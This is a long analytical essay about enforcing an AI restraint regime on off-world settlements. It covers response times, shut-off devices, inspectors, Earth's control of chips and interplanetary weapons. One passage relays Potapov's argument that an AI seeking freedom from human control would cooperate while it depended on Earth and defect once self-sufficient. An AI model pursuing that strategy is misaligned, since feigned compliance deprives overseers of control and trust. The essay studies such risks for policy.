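Designs for much faster trips need far more power. Franklin Chang-Díaz, the former astronaut who invented the VASIMR plasma engine, has proposed using it to reach Mars in 39 days with a 200 MW reactor, 10,000 times as powerful as a 20 kW one. A team at McGill University designed a 45-day flight in which a laser on Earth heats the ship's hydrogen. Nobody has flown either engine in space.

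Even 39 days is too slow for the weeks scenario, which leaves about three weeks for travel. To cross in that time, a ship would have to average about 30 km/s with Mars at its closest and about 220 km/s with Mars at its farthest, and then brake. Fast engines would make more difference in the months scenario, because a ship that can take an inefficient path depends less on launch windows.

### Where each method fails

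The table uses these times in the timing condition. It allows two weeks for detection and decision in the weeks and months scenarios. In the years scenario it allows one year, made up of six months for an infrared survey of the sky and six months to decide, which is the time Israel took to decide about the Syrian reactor. It assumes a ship that is fuelled and ready.

| Method | Place | Time to arrive | Weeks scenario (3 weeks left) | Months scenario (8½ months left) | Years scenario (4 years left) |
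|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off signal to a device on site | all four | 3 seconds to 11 hours | in time | in time | in time |
| Forces at the same planet, moon or icy body | all four | hours to days | in time | in time | in time |
| Flyby strike | Moon | 9 hours | in time | in time | in time |
| Flyby strike | Mars | 2½ months, after a wait of up to 23 | **too late** | only if a window opens within 6 months | in time |
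| Flyby strike | Jupiter | 13 months, after a wait of up to 13 | **too late** | **too late** | in time |
| Flyby strike | Kuiper belt (40 AU) | about 12 years | **too late** | **too late** | **too late** |
| Landing | Moon | 3 days, after a wait of up to 4 weeks | in time, unless a launch period has just closed | in time | in time |
| Landing | Mars | 3 to 9 months, after a wait of up to 26 | **too late** | only if a window opens soon | in time |
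| Landing | Jupiter | 2.7 to 5 years, after a wait of up to 13 months | **too late** | **too late** | just in time at best |
| Landing | Kuiper belt (40 AU) | about 46 years | **too late** | **too late** | **too late** |

Earth can do nearly everything needed on the Moon from home. In the months scenario, whether a response reaches Mars in time depends on when the violation occurs. If it came at a random moment, a 90-day flight would land in time in about a quarter of cases, and a strike would arrive in time in about a third. An ordinary 259-day flight would succeed only if the launch window were open when the governments decided to act. The true odds are lower, because the leaders of a planned violation would not choose a random moment.

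In the years scenario, enforcers appear to reach Mars and Jupiter with time to spare only because the table assumes that they find the site and agree on a response within a year. If detection took six years, as it did for the Syrian reactor, the project would finish before they launched a response.

Beyond the Moon, the outcome depends mostly on what enforcers have already placed there. A ship from Earth can still help against a slow project on Mars or near Jupiter, but it can't reach the Kuiper belt in time.

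### An illustration: AI progress during the flight

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the AI at a rogue site kept improving at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models, with the length of tasks it could complete doubling every 3.6 months. That length would grow about fivefold during a 260-day flight to Mars. If a launch window had just closed, it would grow about 150-fold during the 26-month wait for the next one, and about 770-fold by the time the ship arrived. Starting from 27 hours, fivefold growth would mean tasks that take a skilled person three and a half working weeks, and 770-fold growth would mean tasks that take about ten working years.

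The larger number, 770, depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Changing that time by a tenth either way, the margin from ErnestScribbler's check, gives anything from about 420 to 1,600. The seven-month doubling time of early 2025 gives about 30. Naam would expect slower growth on real work than on benchmarks. The illustration also applies only to a seized data centre with as many chips as a leading company, not to a small hidden site.

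Other forecasters think the pace will rise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect companies to have a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, as a restraint regime would. If governments created the regime only after such systems existed, the five-week scenario would become more plausible, and only the first two rows of the table would offer any protection on Mars.

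### The case for placing enforcers in advance

The philosopher Phil Torres argued in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that a robbery victim gains nothing from living under a government if the police turn up three weeks later. Forethought concludes that, for colonies around other stars, "swift justice must be local". It proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of rules, check industrial build-up and any new AI systems, and stay stronger than the colony it travelled with.

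An AI restraint regime could not use this kind of nightwatchman, at least until researchers had solved the problems that led governments to ban superintelligence. It may not need one within the solar system, where a shut-off device, some sensors and a few resident inspectors would let Earth respond within hours if the operator had not yet disabled them.

The best time to install enforcement equipment is before settlers arrive. *Mission Architecture Using the SpaceX Starship Vehicle* recommends landing at least two uncrewed cargo ships one launch window ahead of the first crews. The equipment could travel on those ships and be running when the settlers arrived. Adding it later would require the consent of people used to living without it.

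Enforcers cannot station a team at a site they don't know about, so guarding known settlements does nothing against a hidden base on an icy body. For remote places, the equipment would have to travel with every ship, as in Forethought's proposal. A single ship that leaves without it could found a base that no officer can reach within five years.

### Captured, corrupted or feared

Officers in a distant settlement can become hostages. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition dump, Bosnian Serb forces seized more than 300 United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets, and the air strikes stopped. Settlers on Mars could use resident inspectors in the same way to discourage a strike from Earth. They would hardly need to restrain the inspectors, who could not leave the only habitat. An automatic device avoids this problem but is easier to disable than a team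 that can defend itself.

Bribery and friendship can also corrupt inspectors, and are harder to notice. In Britain's American colonies, customs officers routinely took money to overlook smuggled molasses. By the early 1760s the customs service cost about £8,000 a year and collected about £2,000. London noticed the shortfall because it could compare the duty collected with the trade. Earth could similarly compare inspectors' reports with readings from orbit, but a rogue project using a few hundred chips might barely change the heat or power figures.

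Britain's remedy was to send troops to Boston in 1768 to support the customs service, which made its officers feared. In March 1770 soldiers fired into a crowd and killed five people. Resentment of the troops helped to start the revolution they were there to prevent. Torres describes the general form of this problem, known in international relations as the security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defences as preparations for attack and arms itself in response.

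On Mars the proportions would be worse than in Boston. The first crewed ships might carry 10 to 20 people each, so a team of six inspectors could make up a third of the people aboard. If the inspectors were armed, the settlers could reasonably regard them as an occupying force. The Outer Space Treaty also weighs against arming them, since it forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit around them, but settlers would probably find those no more reassuring.

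Reciprocity might reduce the fear. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China move their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect, so each side gives up as much secrecy as the other. A settlement that accepted inspectors from Earth could ask to send its own to Earth's data centres. The arrangement would be unequal, because Earth has most of the chips and nearly all the weapons, but the settlers could at least check that Earth was keeping its own rules.

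Devices bring a different risk, which Forethought discusses for its nightwatchmen. If they all share one design, a single flaw exposes every site, but giving each site its own design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose any design has a 5% chance of a flaw that a rogue project could exploit. Across ten sites, a shared design has a 5% chance of exposing all ten, while ten separate designs have about a 40% chance of exposing at least one. If a single rogue system can endanger everyone, as MIRI believes, the shared design is safer.

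Two independent devices at every site would be even safer. A project would have to beat both, which lowers its chance of escaping shutdown to 0.25% if the devices' flaws are unrelated. But there would be more false alarms, because either device could shut the site down by mistake. In a young settlement, the same computers might run the air supply, so a mistaken shutdown could cut it off.

Forethought is wary of its own proposal because a permanent enforcer could lock in bad rules and would need extensive surveillance of industry. It says that nobody should trust any present government with such power, and that it would probably oppose the scheme if engineers could not guarantee that the enforcer would stick to its narrow list. A shut-off device limited to AI chips would grant much less power, but a weaker form of the objection still applies, since whoever controls the device can also threaten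 to turn off a settlement's computers during a quarrel about taxes or independence.

### Who may give the order

Even with a device in place, someone has to decide to use it. A signal crosses the solar system in hours at most, but governments can take months to decide. If Earth needed six months to agree on a response, a device on Mars would receive its order long after a five-week project had finished. Local officers therefore need authority to act without asking Earth. They would need it most if the Sun blocked communications, or if the operator was breaking into the control room while the officers waited for a reply.

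Delegating the authority to use force is dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its officers had no contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer who happened to be on board, dissuaded him.

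A regime could limit the danger by letting inspectors take only reversible actions on their own authority. Two inspectors from rival states, acting together, might cut the power to a site's AI chips for a fixed period on evidence defined in advance, such as broken seals or missing chips. Life support would have to run on separate computers. If the inspectors were wrong, the settlement would lose a few days of computing. Destroying the site would still require an order from Earth, which inspectors on Mars could receive within an hour if the governments had already agreed on the conditions for giving it.

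## Earth's control over chips and the end of off-world dependence

Inspectors and shut-off devices matter less if a settlement cannot get enough chips for a rogue project. Every advanced chip now comes from Earth, so whoever controls the chip factories and the launch sites controls how much computing a settlement can have. That control would weaken as settlements learned to make more of their own equipment, and end once they could make chips.

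### Why Earth controls the supply

Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the H100, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures it, and nearly all the fast memory it needs comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. A government that wants to stop a settlement from making advanced chips can begin by tracking a few hundred of these machines.

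Controls of this kind have had mixed results on Earth. Since 2019 the Dutch government has refused to let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using older equipment. The ban slowed China's chip industry, but it also gave China a strong reason to build its own machines. A settlement under embargo would have the same reason to build its own, but it would lack the resources of a large industrial country.

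Settlements would also need spare parts, medicines and launches from Earth, and propellant until they could make it from local ice or air. SpaceX says it has carried more than 80% of all mass launched to orbit each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). The United States licenses SpaceX's launches, so an embargo would be easy to organise with US support but would achieve little if the US government sided with the settlement.

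Chips are also easy to hide. The silicon in an H100 weighs about 1.5 grams, so the silicon for 100,000 H100s weighs about 150 kg and would fit in a large suitcase. Memory and packaging add weight, but complete servers for the same chips weigh 1,600 tonnes. A settlement that made its own racks, radiators and power supplies would need to import only the packaged chips, so inspectors at the launch site would have far less to look for.

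### Why chips come last

Industrial closure is the share of its own equipment, by mass or by type, that a settlement can make without imports. Engineers worked out the idea in detail at a 1980 NASA summer study on whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself. In the published proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) distinguish three tests of closure. A factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient quantity and fast enough.

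Most of the mass needed for off-world industry is easy to find on the Moon. The soil of its dark plains is about 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium, which provides the main ingredients for metal frames, glass and solar cells. Some other elements are very scarce. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a lunar factory would have to process about 75,000 tonnes of soil for each tonne of copper.

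The 1980 team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory would need to process to make each kilogram of its own equipment. If the equipment contained the 84 elements that American industry uses, making all of it would take 2,984 kg. A factory redesigned around 18 common elements would need only 45 kg. In both cases, 2 to 14 kg was enough to supply more than 90% of the mass. Since the last few per cent required ten to a thousand times more digging, the team suggested that a factory might do better to make 90 to 95% of its mass on the Moon and import the rest as "vitamins".

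This calculation covers only raw elements. A factory also needs machines to turn them into parts, and those machines have parts that must also be made. Making an aluminium beam takes a furnace and a mould, but making a modern chip takes hundreds of processing steps, silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion, and patterns aligned to within a few nanometres.

Because chips weigh so little, the share of equipment by mass that a settlement makes locally can overstate its independence. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that a factory making 99% of its mass locally can still depend completely on the last 1%, such as electronics, seals, catalysts or medicines. In the study's example, a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year needs about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. Making all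 of it on site would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 MW, which is about 195 times the output of the lunar reactor that NASA has asked companies to design.

A settlement that makes only some of its own supplies still saves a lot of freight. Turyshev models a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes of products a year but imports a tenth of that mass as feedstock. Over ten years, after a three-year start-up, the plant cuts deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. A settlement could become much cheaper to supply long before it could survive without supplies, and Earth's control over it would barely weaken in the meantime.

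### Factories that copy themselves

The 1980 team sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from local soil. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the team assumed that each copy would take a year, which implied a power supply of 1.7 MW. After ten years of doubling, total capacity would be about a thousand times the original. Earlier studies had aimed to make only 90 to 96% of the mass in space, but this team aimed for 100%, including chips. It allowed 7 tonnes and 20 kW for the chip plant.

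That allowance now looks outdated. The leading microprocessors of 1980 had tens of thousands of transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. A single ASML machine weighs about 25 times as much as the whole chip plant in the design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also reprints a forecast that pilot plants would exist by 2000, growing from a seed of less than 50 tonnes and doubling in as little as two months, but nobody has built one.

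Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, a NASA study that first appeared in 2013, start with a simpler first shipment of 7.7 tonnes that cannot copy itself. Robots controlled from Earth use it to build cruder machines, which are 2.5 times as heavy because early lunar alloys would be poor. Each later generation has better materials and makes more of its own electronics, as the table shows.

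| Generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | complete machines |
| 2 | very little | boxes of finished electronics |
| 3 | 90% | chips |
| 4 | 95% | chips, including those for the first lunar chip-making machines |
| 5 | 99% | a small remainder, since the Moon now makes its own chips |
| 6 | 100% | nothing |

In this model the process takes about 20 years and needs only 12 to 41 tonnes of cargo from Earth. With 12 tonnes, it ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, while 41 tonnes allows faster manufacturing and produces up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough and leave out the cost of developing the technology.

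Importing chips is much easier for a small off-world factory than making them, because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of the factory's effort. But if the industry keeps multiplying, so does the number of chips it needs, and within a few decades even these tiny parts become too expensive to launch. An industry that grew slowly could keep buying them from Earth.

The results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. In the model, each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speed, each generation could need ten years to build the next. When Turyshev recalculated the first generation's output with slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts rejected, it fell from 24.5 tonnes a year to 2.24. The time the first machines would need to build a second generation 2.5 times their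 weight rose from about nine months to more than eight years.

### How small a self-sufficient settlement could be

Estimates of how many people an off-world settlement needs range from about a hundred to a million, mainly because they assume different goals for the settlement. The French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 people might be enough to survive on Mars if they shared their work well. Metzger and colleagues cite a 1980s estimate by the physicist Gerard O'Neill that a colony in orbit could pay its way only with more than 10,000 people. Elon Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million.

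A settlement of 110 people might maintain its air supply and grow its crops, but it would not make AI chips. TSMC alone employed more than 80,000 people in 2024, and it buys its machines, chemicals and memory from other companies. For chip-making, Musk's figure of a million people looks more realistic than Salotti's 110, unless machines do most of the work.

When robots do the work, the number of people matters less than the number of different machines and processes. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that a finite set of machines can make all other machines, since Earth's industry already does so, but that nobody knew how small the set could be. Nobody has measured the minimum since. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests keeping the list of materials short by building mostly from common lunar minerals and using asteroid material for what the Moon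 lacks. That would help more with metals and structures than with chips.

### What AI and robots might change

Since 2025 several writers have argued that AI could shorten this process. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an economy in which AI and dextrous robots can do almost all skilled work, and so could build more factories, power plants and chips with little human help. Doubling the number of factories and robots would then more than double output, because the larger number of AIs would also find ways to work more efficiently. The main barriers are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply.

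In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) thinks a machine-run industry beyond Earth could become independent over several decades to a century, and that high-precision parts would be the last thing it stopped importing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives a heuristic estimate of 50 to 200 years, and notes that no machine today can repair or copy itself off Earth without supplies from home. Turyshev expects broad industrial renewal to take several decades after the first pilot plants, and says nobody can yet date full independence.

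These forecasts came out within months of each other and none rests on a working example, so their agreement on "decades" is weak evidence. AI can speed up the work, since designs can reach Mars in minutes and software can run thousands of robots at once, but a settlement would still have to make or import its first lithography machine.

A settlement might do without the best chipmaking machines by making older kinds of chip. Manufacturers made chips without extreme ultraviolet light around 2013, but those chips did roughly a hundredth as much AI work per watt as an H100. Matching 100,000 H100s with them would take about 13 GW instead of 130 MW. The settlement would need a hundred times the radiator area, and a telescope could detect the site from ten times as far away. The first computers that a settlement made entirely on its own would therefore probably be the easiest to find.

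Potapov's main argument is that an AI system that wanted freedom from human control would gain little by fighting early, when a conflict would cut it off from the parts it needed. It could do better by cooperating while it built up industry elsewhere, since people would have less power to shut it down as it came to need Earth less. He presents this as a reason to expect peace, though without a formal model. It is also a warning for enforcers, because a settlement that obeys the rules while it depends on Earth may stop obeying them once it can do without Earth.

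If off-world settlements need AI that can replace most skilled workers to become self-sufficient, a restraint regime that bans the most capable systems would also delay the end of Earth's control over their supplies. The delay could be short, because robots that run a factory may need far less general ability than the banned systems have.

### What companies and NASA have built so far

SpaceX has the most ambitious plans. On an investor call in August 2026, Musk promised factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, that would build satellites "faster than you think" (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Patrick Suermann, who teaches construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the idea made sense because a launch from the Moon needs less fuel. SpaceX's share prospectus is more cautious, warning investors that its work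 on lunar industry is at an early stage and may never be commercially viable. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* emphasizes this contrast, but American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is weaker evidence of SpaceX's private expectations than the headline suggests.

Musk's plan to build AI satellites on the Moon would leave Earth in control of the chips. The prospectus describes making the satellites from lunar materials and shipping the chips from Earth (Osmonbekov 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). Shipping them makes sense because they weigh so little. Musk thinks 100 GW of AI computing in space may be possible by 2030 (Uko 2026, *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory*). At the H100's power use, that would take about 77 million chips, whose silicon would weigh about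 115 tonnes, or roughly one Starship load. No company would build a chip factory on the Moon to save a few launches. If output then tripled every year, as Metzger and colleagues assume for lunar industry, five years later the silicon alone would weigh 28,000 tonnes a year, and a lunar chip factory might become profitable.

SpaceX and Tesla plan to make chips themselves, but in Texas. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports that their Terafab plant is to have 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, with a first phase costing $16.8 billion. Construction began at a second site, in Austin, in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026). Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, describes concrete foundations, steel reinforcement ready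 for the next sections and a growing area of cleared ground by late September. If the plant succeeds, SpaceX could supply a settlement with chips without buying them from outsiders.

NASA's lunar base is mostly contracts so far. On 7 November 2026 the agency chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries to the Moon over the next decade, and it awarded three companies a combined $1.3 billion for separate work. None of these contracts pays for a factory that could copy itself. According to Osmonbekov, NASA would build up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, then start making the base habitable for astronauts.

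Some strategists want governments to end dependence on Earth. Garretson (2026), a retired US Air Force officer, argues in *Resilience from Above* that the United States should build a supply chain in space that could replace satellites even after an attack on Earth's launch sites. He notes that NASA spends less than 2% of the annual cost of its Artemis Moon programme on learning to use space resources. He also describes an electromagnetic launcher that four Starships could deliver to the Moon and that could throw 4,380 tonnes a year off its surface. Governments that followed his advice would give up the control over supplies that an AI restraint regime would rely on.

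### What an embargo would do to a stocked site

Suppose a settlement on Mars already has 100,000 H100s when Earth stops all deliveries. This is far beyond anything planned, since the site would need 130 MW, or about 1,300 reactors of the size NASA wants for the Moon. Turyshev's equation for a stock of equipment describes what happens next:

dK/dt = P − δK

K is the number of working chips, P is the number added each year and δ is the rate at which they fail. An embargo sets P to zero, so the stock shrinks by a fixed share each year.

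The failure rate is an assumption, since nobody has run a large data centre on Mars. Forethought's figure for data centres in orbit is about 9% a year. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days, which is also about 9% a year. Some of those chips may have worked again after a repair, so permanent losses could be lower. Dust, radiation and poor maintenance on Mars could make them higher.

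| Chips failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86,000 | 74,000 | 54,000 |
| 9% | 62,000 | 39,000 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |

If the site lost 9% of its chips each year, it could still repeat GPT-4's training run in about four days after five years of embargo, compared with two or three days at the start. It could do about 600 such runs over the five years. Software that became 10% more efficient each year would make up for the lost chips, and Scher and colleagues' trend is much faster than that.

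Other equipment might fail first. In Turyshev's example of 20 identical machines that each last 30 years on average, about three would fail over five years without deliveries, and eight spares would be enough with more than 99% confidence. But a data centre depends on many kinds of machine. If it had 100 kinds, each with an independent 99% chance of having enough spares, there would be only a 37% chance that none ran out. Shortages would more likely reduce the site's computing than end it, because engineers could strip parts from idle racks and losing one kind of pump would rarely stop a whole site. By Turyshev's figures, the site's reactors would split about 150 kg of uranium a year, and the first load of fuel could last for many years.

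People are more vulnerable to an embargo than computers are. Turyshev estimates that 1,000 residents would need 74 tonnes of stored dry food to get through 120 days without a harvest. A total embargo on a settlement that could not yet feed itself would amount to a threat to starve everyone there, including those who had nothing to do with the rogue project. Few governments would want to carry out that threat, and the settlers would know that. An embargo on chips alone would be easier to keep up, since life support can run on old, simple electronics.

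A settlement could also begin a project just after a delivery, and an embargo would then have no effect until the next launch window. It would therefore be useless in the weeks and months scenarios. In the years scenario, an embargo would stop a small hidden stock from growing, and the project might need many more chips to finish. It would do little against a site that already had enough chips.

Earth's control over chips works best before launch. Governments could limit each settlement to the computing it needs for life support, science and industry, and supply replacement chips only in exchange for old ones. Expiring licences would also let Earth disable chips already at a settlement, if the hardware could resist tampering by people who had years of private access to it.

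### Could an off-world economy outgrow Earth?

A settlement that achieved full closure might become stronger than the governments trying to restrain it. Metzger and colleagues estimate that lunar industry would use about 10^15 joules a year by its fifth generation and could then triple every year as it spread to the asteroids. At that rate, it would pass the energy use of the United States, about 10^20 joules a year, within 11 years, and 12 years later it would use a million times as much as the United States. They call this a national security risk, because the first country to start would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power".

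The time to overtake is easy to calculate. If Earth uses E joules a year, the off-world economy starts at S and multiplies by g each year, and Earth doesn't grow, then

t = ln(E/S) / ln g

Humanity uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year. An industry that starts at 10^15 joules a year and triples annually would need about 12 years to reach that level. At 10% annual growth, which is fast by historical standards, it would need about 140 years.

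Tripling every year requires every essential part to keep pace. Turyshev notes that each class of equipment must grow faster than it wears out, and that a surplus of steel cannot replace missing electronics. A settlement that makes everything except chips can grow only as fast as Earth sells it chips. The calculation above begins only once a settlement can make everything it needs, which may be many decades away.

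Critics of the outgrowing argument reply that the contest would be decided before then. Robots and AI that could triple an economy on the Moon every year could presumably do something similar on Earth, where the mines, factories and skilled workers already are. Whoever led that growth would soon have most of the world's industry and could decide who settled space, or own the settlements.

Earth would run into limits sooner, though. If reactors supplied 64 times today's energy use, their heat would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. At one doubling a year, Earth would reach that level in six years. If it then stopped growing, the off-world industry in the example would overtake it after about 16 years instead of 12. If the two economies were truly separate, growth on Earth would delay this by only four years, so the critics' case depends on someone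 using an early lead to take control.

An AI restraint regime weakens that reply. By limiting AI, governments would also slow the rapid growth on Earth that critics expect to decide the outcome. A settlement that escaped the rules and no longer needed Earth's chips could then grow much faster than the countries that obeyed them.

The off-world economy could not overtake Earth unnoticed. In the 12-year example, it would be using about 80 GW five years before it overtook Earth, or about 0.4% of the energy humanity uses today. An infrared survey like WISE could detect that much heat from ordinary warm radiators almost as far away as Neptune.

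## Attack and defence between settlements around one star

Once a settlement can make its own chips, an embargo no longer limits what it can build. If the settlement also expels the inspectors and disables their devices, governments on Earth must either give up or use force. Nobody has fought a war between worlds, so the evidence comes from physics, military writing about satellites, and an argument about asteroids that began in the 1960s. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), Ćirković defends space settlement and dismisses talk of galaxy-destroying weapons as bad science fiction, but he accepts that people could use much smaller weapons between planets.

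A situation is defence-dominant if defending something takes fewer resources than destroying or seizing it, and offence-dominant if the reverse is true. Between planets, this depends on the weapon and even more on the target.

### Impactors

An object of mass m moving at speed v carries kinetic energy of ½mv², so speed matters more than mass. A 100-tonne craft, about one Starship load, moving at 30 km/s carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or about 11 kilotons of TNT, slightly less than the Hiroshima bomb. If the same craft took the slowest ordinary path to Mars, it would hit at about 5.7 km/s and release only 0.4 kilotons.

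Attackers using only methane engines would have to start with about 3,300 tonnes for every tonne that reached 30 km/s. A swing past Jupiter could cancel a craft's motion around the Sun, so that it fell back inwards and met Mars at more than 30 km/s, but the detour would take years. A state with nuclear weapons has an easier option, since a one-tonne warhead can release about a megaton, roughly 90 times the energy of the 100-tonne craft at 30 km/s.

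At 30 km/s an impactor takes 29 days to cross 0.5 AU, a little more than the distance from Earth to Mars at its closest. The target would probably have most of that time as warning, because rocket engines are bright. According to *Colder Wars*, an essay that otherwise expects attackers to win, existing telescopes could have seen a Space Shuttle launch from beyond Pluto's orbit.

A space station with a month's warning could avoid an unguided rock by changing its velocity by 1 m/s ten days before impact. A million-tonne station would need about 270 tonnes of propellant to do this. But a guided impactor could follow the station using small engines, because it has far less mass.

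The defenders might do better to scatter gravel in its path. At 30 km/s, each gram hits with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. The attackers could respond by splitting the craft into a thousand pieces of 100 kg, each with the energy of 11 tonnes of TNT, enough to wreck a habitat in orbit. Splitting helps only against fragile targets, because breaking into a deep tunnel requires all the energy to hit one place.

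### Lasers

A laser beam arrives at the speed of light, but it spreads on the way. The radius of the spot it makes is roughly

r = 1.22 λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. The table uses infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a target 0.5 AU away. The powers come from *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (2024). DE-STAR is a proposed array of many small lasers in orbit that would work in step to push asteroids away from Earth.

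| Width of array | Power | Spot radius at 0.5 AU | Brightness compared with sunlight at Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 70 kW | 9 km | one five-millionth |
| 1 km | 700 MW | 90 m | 20 times |
| 10 km | 70 GW | 9 m | 200,000 times |

*Space Weapons* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, estimates that shooting down missiles from orbit would take lasers with millions of watts of power and mirrors about 10 m wide. With 10 MW, such a laser could burn a target a few thousand kilometres away, but at 0.5 AU its beam would be far fainter than sunlight, and more power would not make it useful.

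The 1 km array would heat a dark surface to about 830 K, which would ruin solar panels and radiators and weaken an aluminium hull. The 10 km array would boil away about 4 mm of steel a second. Its listed power of 70 GW is optimistic, because that is about two-thirds of the sunlight that falls on a disc 10 km wide, and today's solar panels and lasers would together convert perhaps an eighth. Even at that efficiency, the beam would boil away nearly 1 mm of steel a second.

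Distance also makes aiming difficult. According to ToughSF's *Space Warship Design II* (2016), a blog post for science-fiction writers, light delay is negligible for lasers out to about 300,000 km, which light crosses in one second. At 0.5 AU, the attackers see the target as it was four minutes ago, and the beam needs another four minutes to arrive. A ship 100 m wide that moved by its own width in a random direction every eight minutes would be very hard to hit. With methane engines, this would use about 2% of the ship's mass a day, so it could keep dodging for days. A large habitat could hardly dodge at all. Buildings on a planet cannot dodge, but the planet's rotation hides them from the laser for about half of each day.

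Nobody has built anything like the 10 km array. Its lasers would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a wavelength, and aiming it at a 9 m spot would be like hitting an orange on the Moon from Earth. If engineers solved both problems, no place in the solar system would be out of range. The safe-distance study calculates how far from Earth an array must be to keep its light on the planet below 100 W per square metre, about 7% of the strength of sunlight. By the spot formula, an array with its lasers out of step would have to be more than 10 million km away. If they were in step, the beam would exceed that limit out to about 800 AU, nearly 30 times as far as Neptune.

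### Redirected asteroids

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push one onto a collision course. They estimated that an asteroid 1.5 km across would hit with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of a natural impact on that scale at one in a few thousand per century, and thought that misuse of deflection technology was probably much more likely.

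Sagan and Ostro's best example was the asteroid 1991 OA. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could steer it into Earth in 2070. Such opportunities were rare among the asteroids known at the time, perhaps one in a century. But once astronomers had catalogued all of the roughly 2,000 large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one, divert it and make it hit. Sagan and Ostro therefore wanted to build the catalogue but postpone deflection technology until somebody found an asteroid on a collision course, since there would probably still be decades to prepare.

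Deudney makes asteroids central to his case against settling space. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* sets out his reasoning before disagreeing with it. Settlers who mined asteroids might move them routinely, and they would not have to live in the climate they ruined by bombarding another planet. Mars is also closer to the asteroid belt than Earth and has weaker gravity, so it could attack Earth more easily than Earth could attack it.

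Deudney wrote in the Open Forum essay *Planet wars* that if NASA's DART mission succeeded in moving an asteroid, humanity would have demonstrated a destructive power far beyond that of nuclear weapons. DART succeeded in September 2022, but it changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by less than 3 mm/s. Preston and colleagues calculate that bringing down an asteroid that would otherwise pass halfway between Earth and the Moon requires changing its speed by at least several tens of metres a second, about 10,000 times as much. Starting a decade earlier would reduce the change needed to under 1 m/s, still more than 200 times what DART achieved.

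The push must also be precise. An error of 1% could move the point of impact by about 1,000 km, and hitting a particular large target on Earth would require an accuracy of one part in 10,000. Preston and colleagues describe a machine that uses about 1 MW of solar power to throw one kilogram of the asteroid backwards each second at 1 km/s. Such machines could take months to move an object like the one that flattened 2,500 km² of Siberian forest in 1908. During that time the targets could respond, and the attackers might change their minds.

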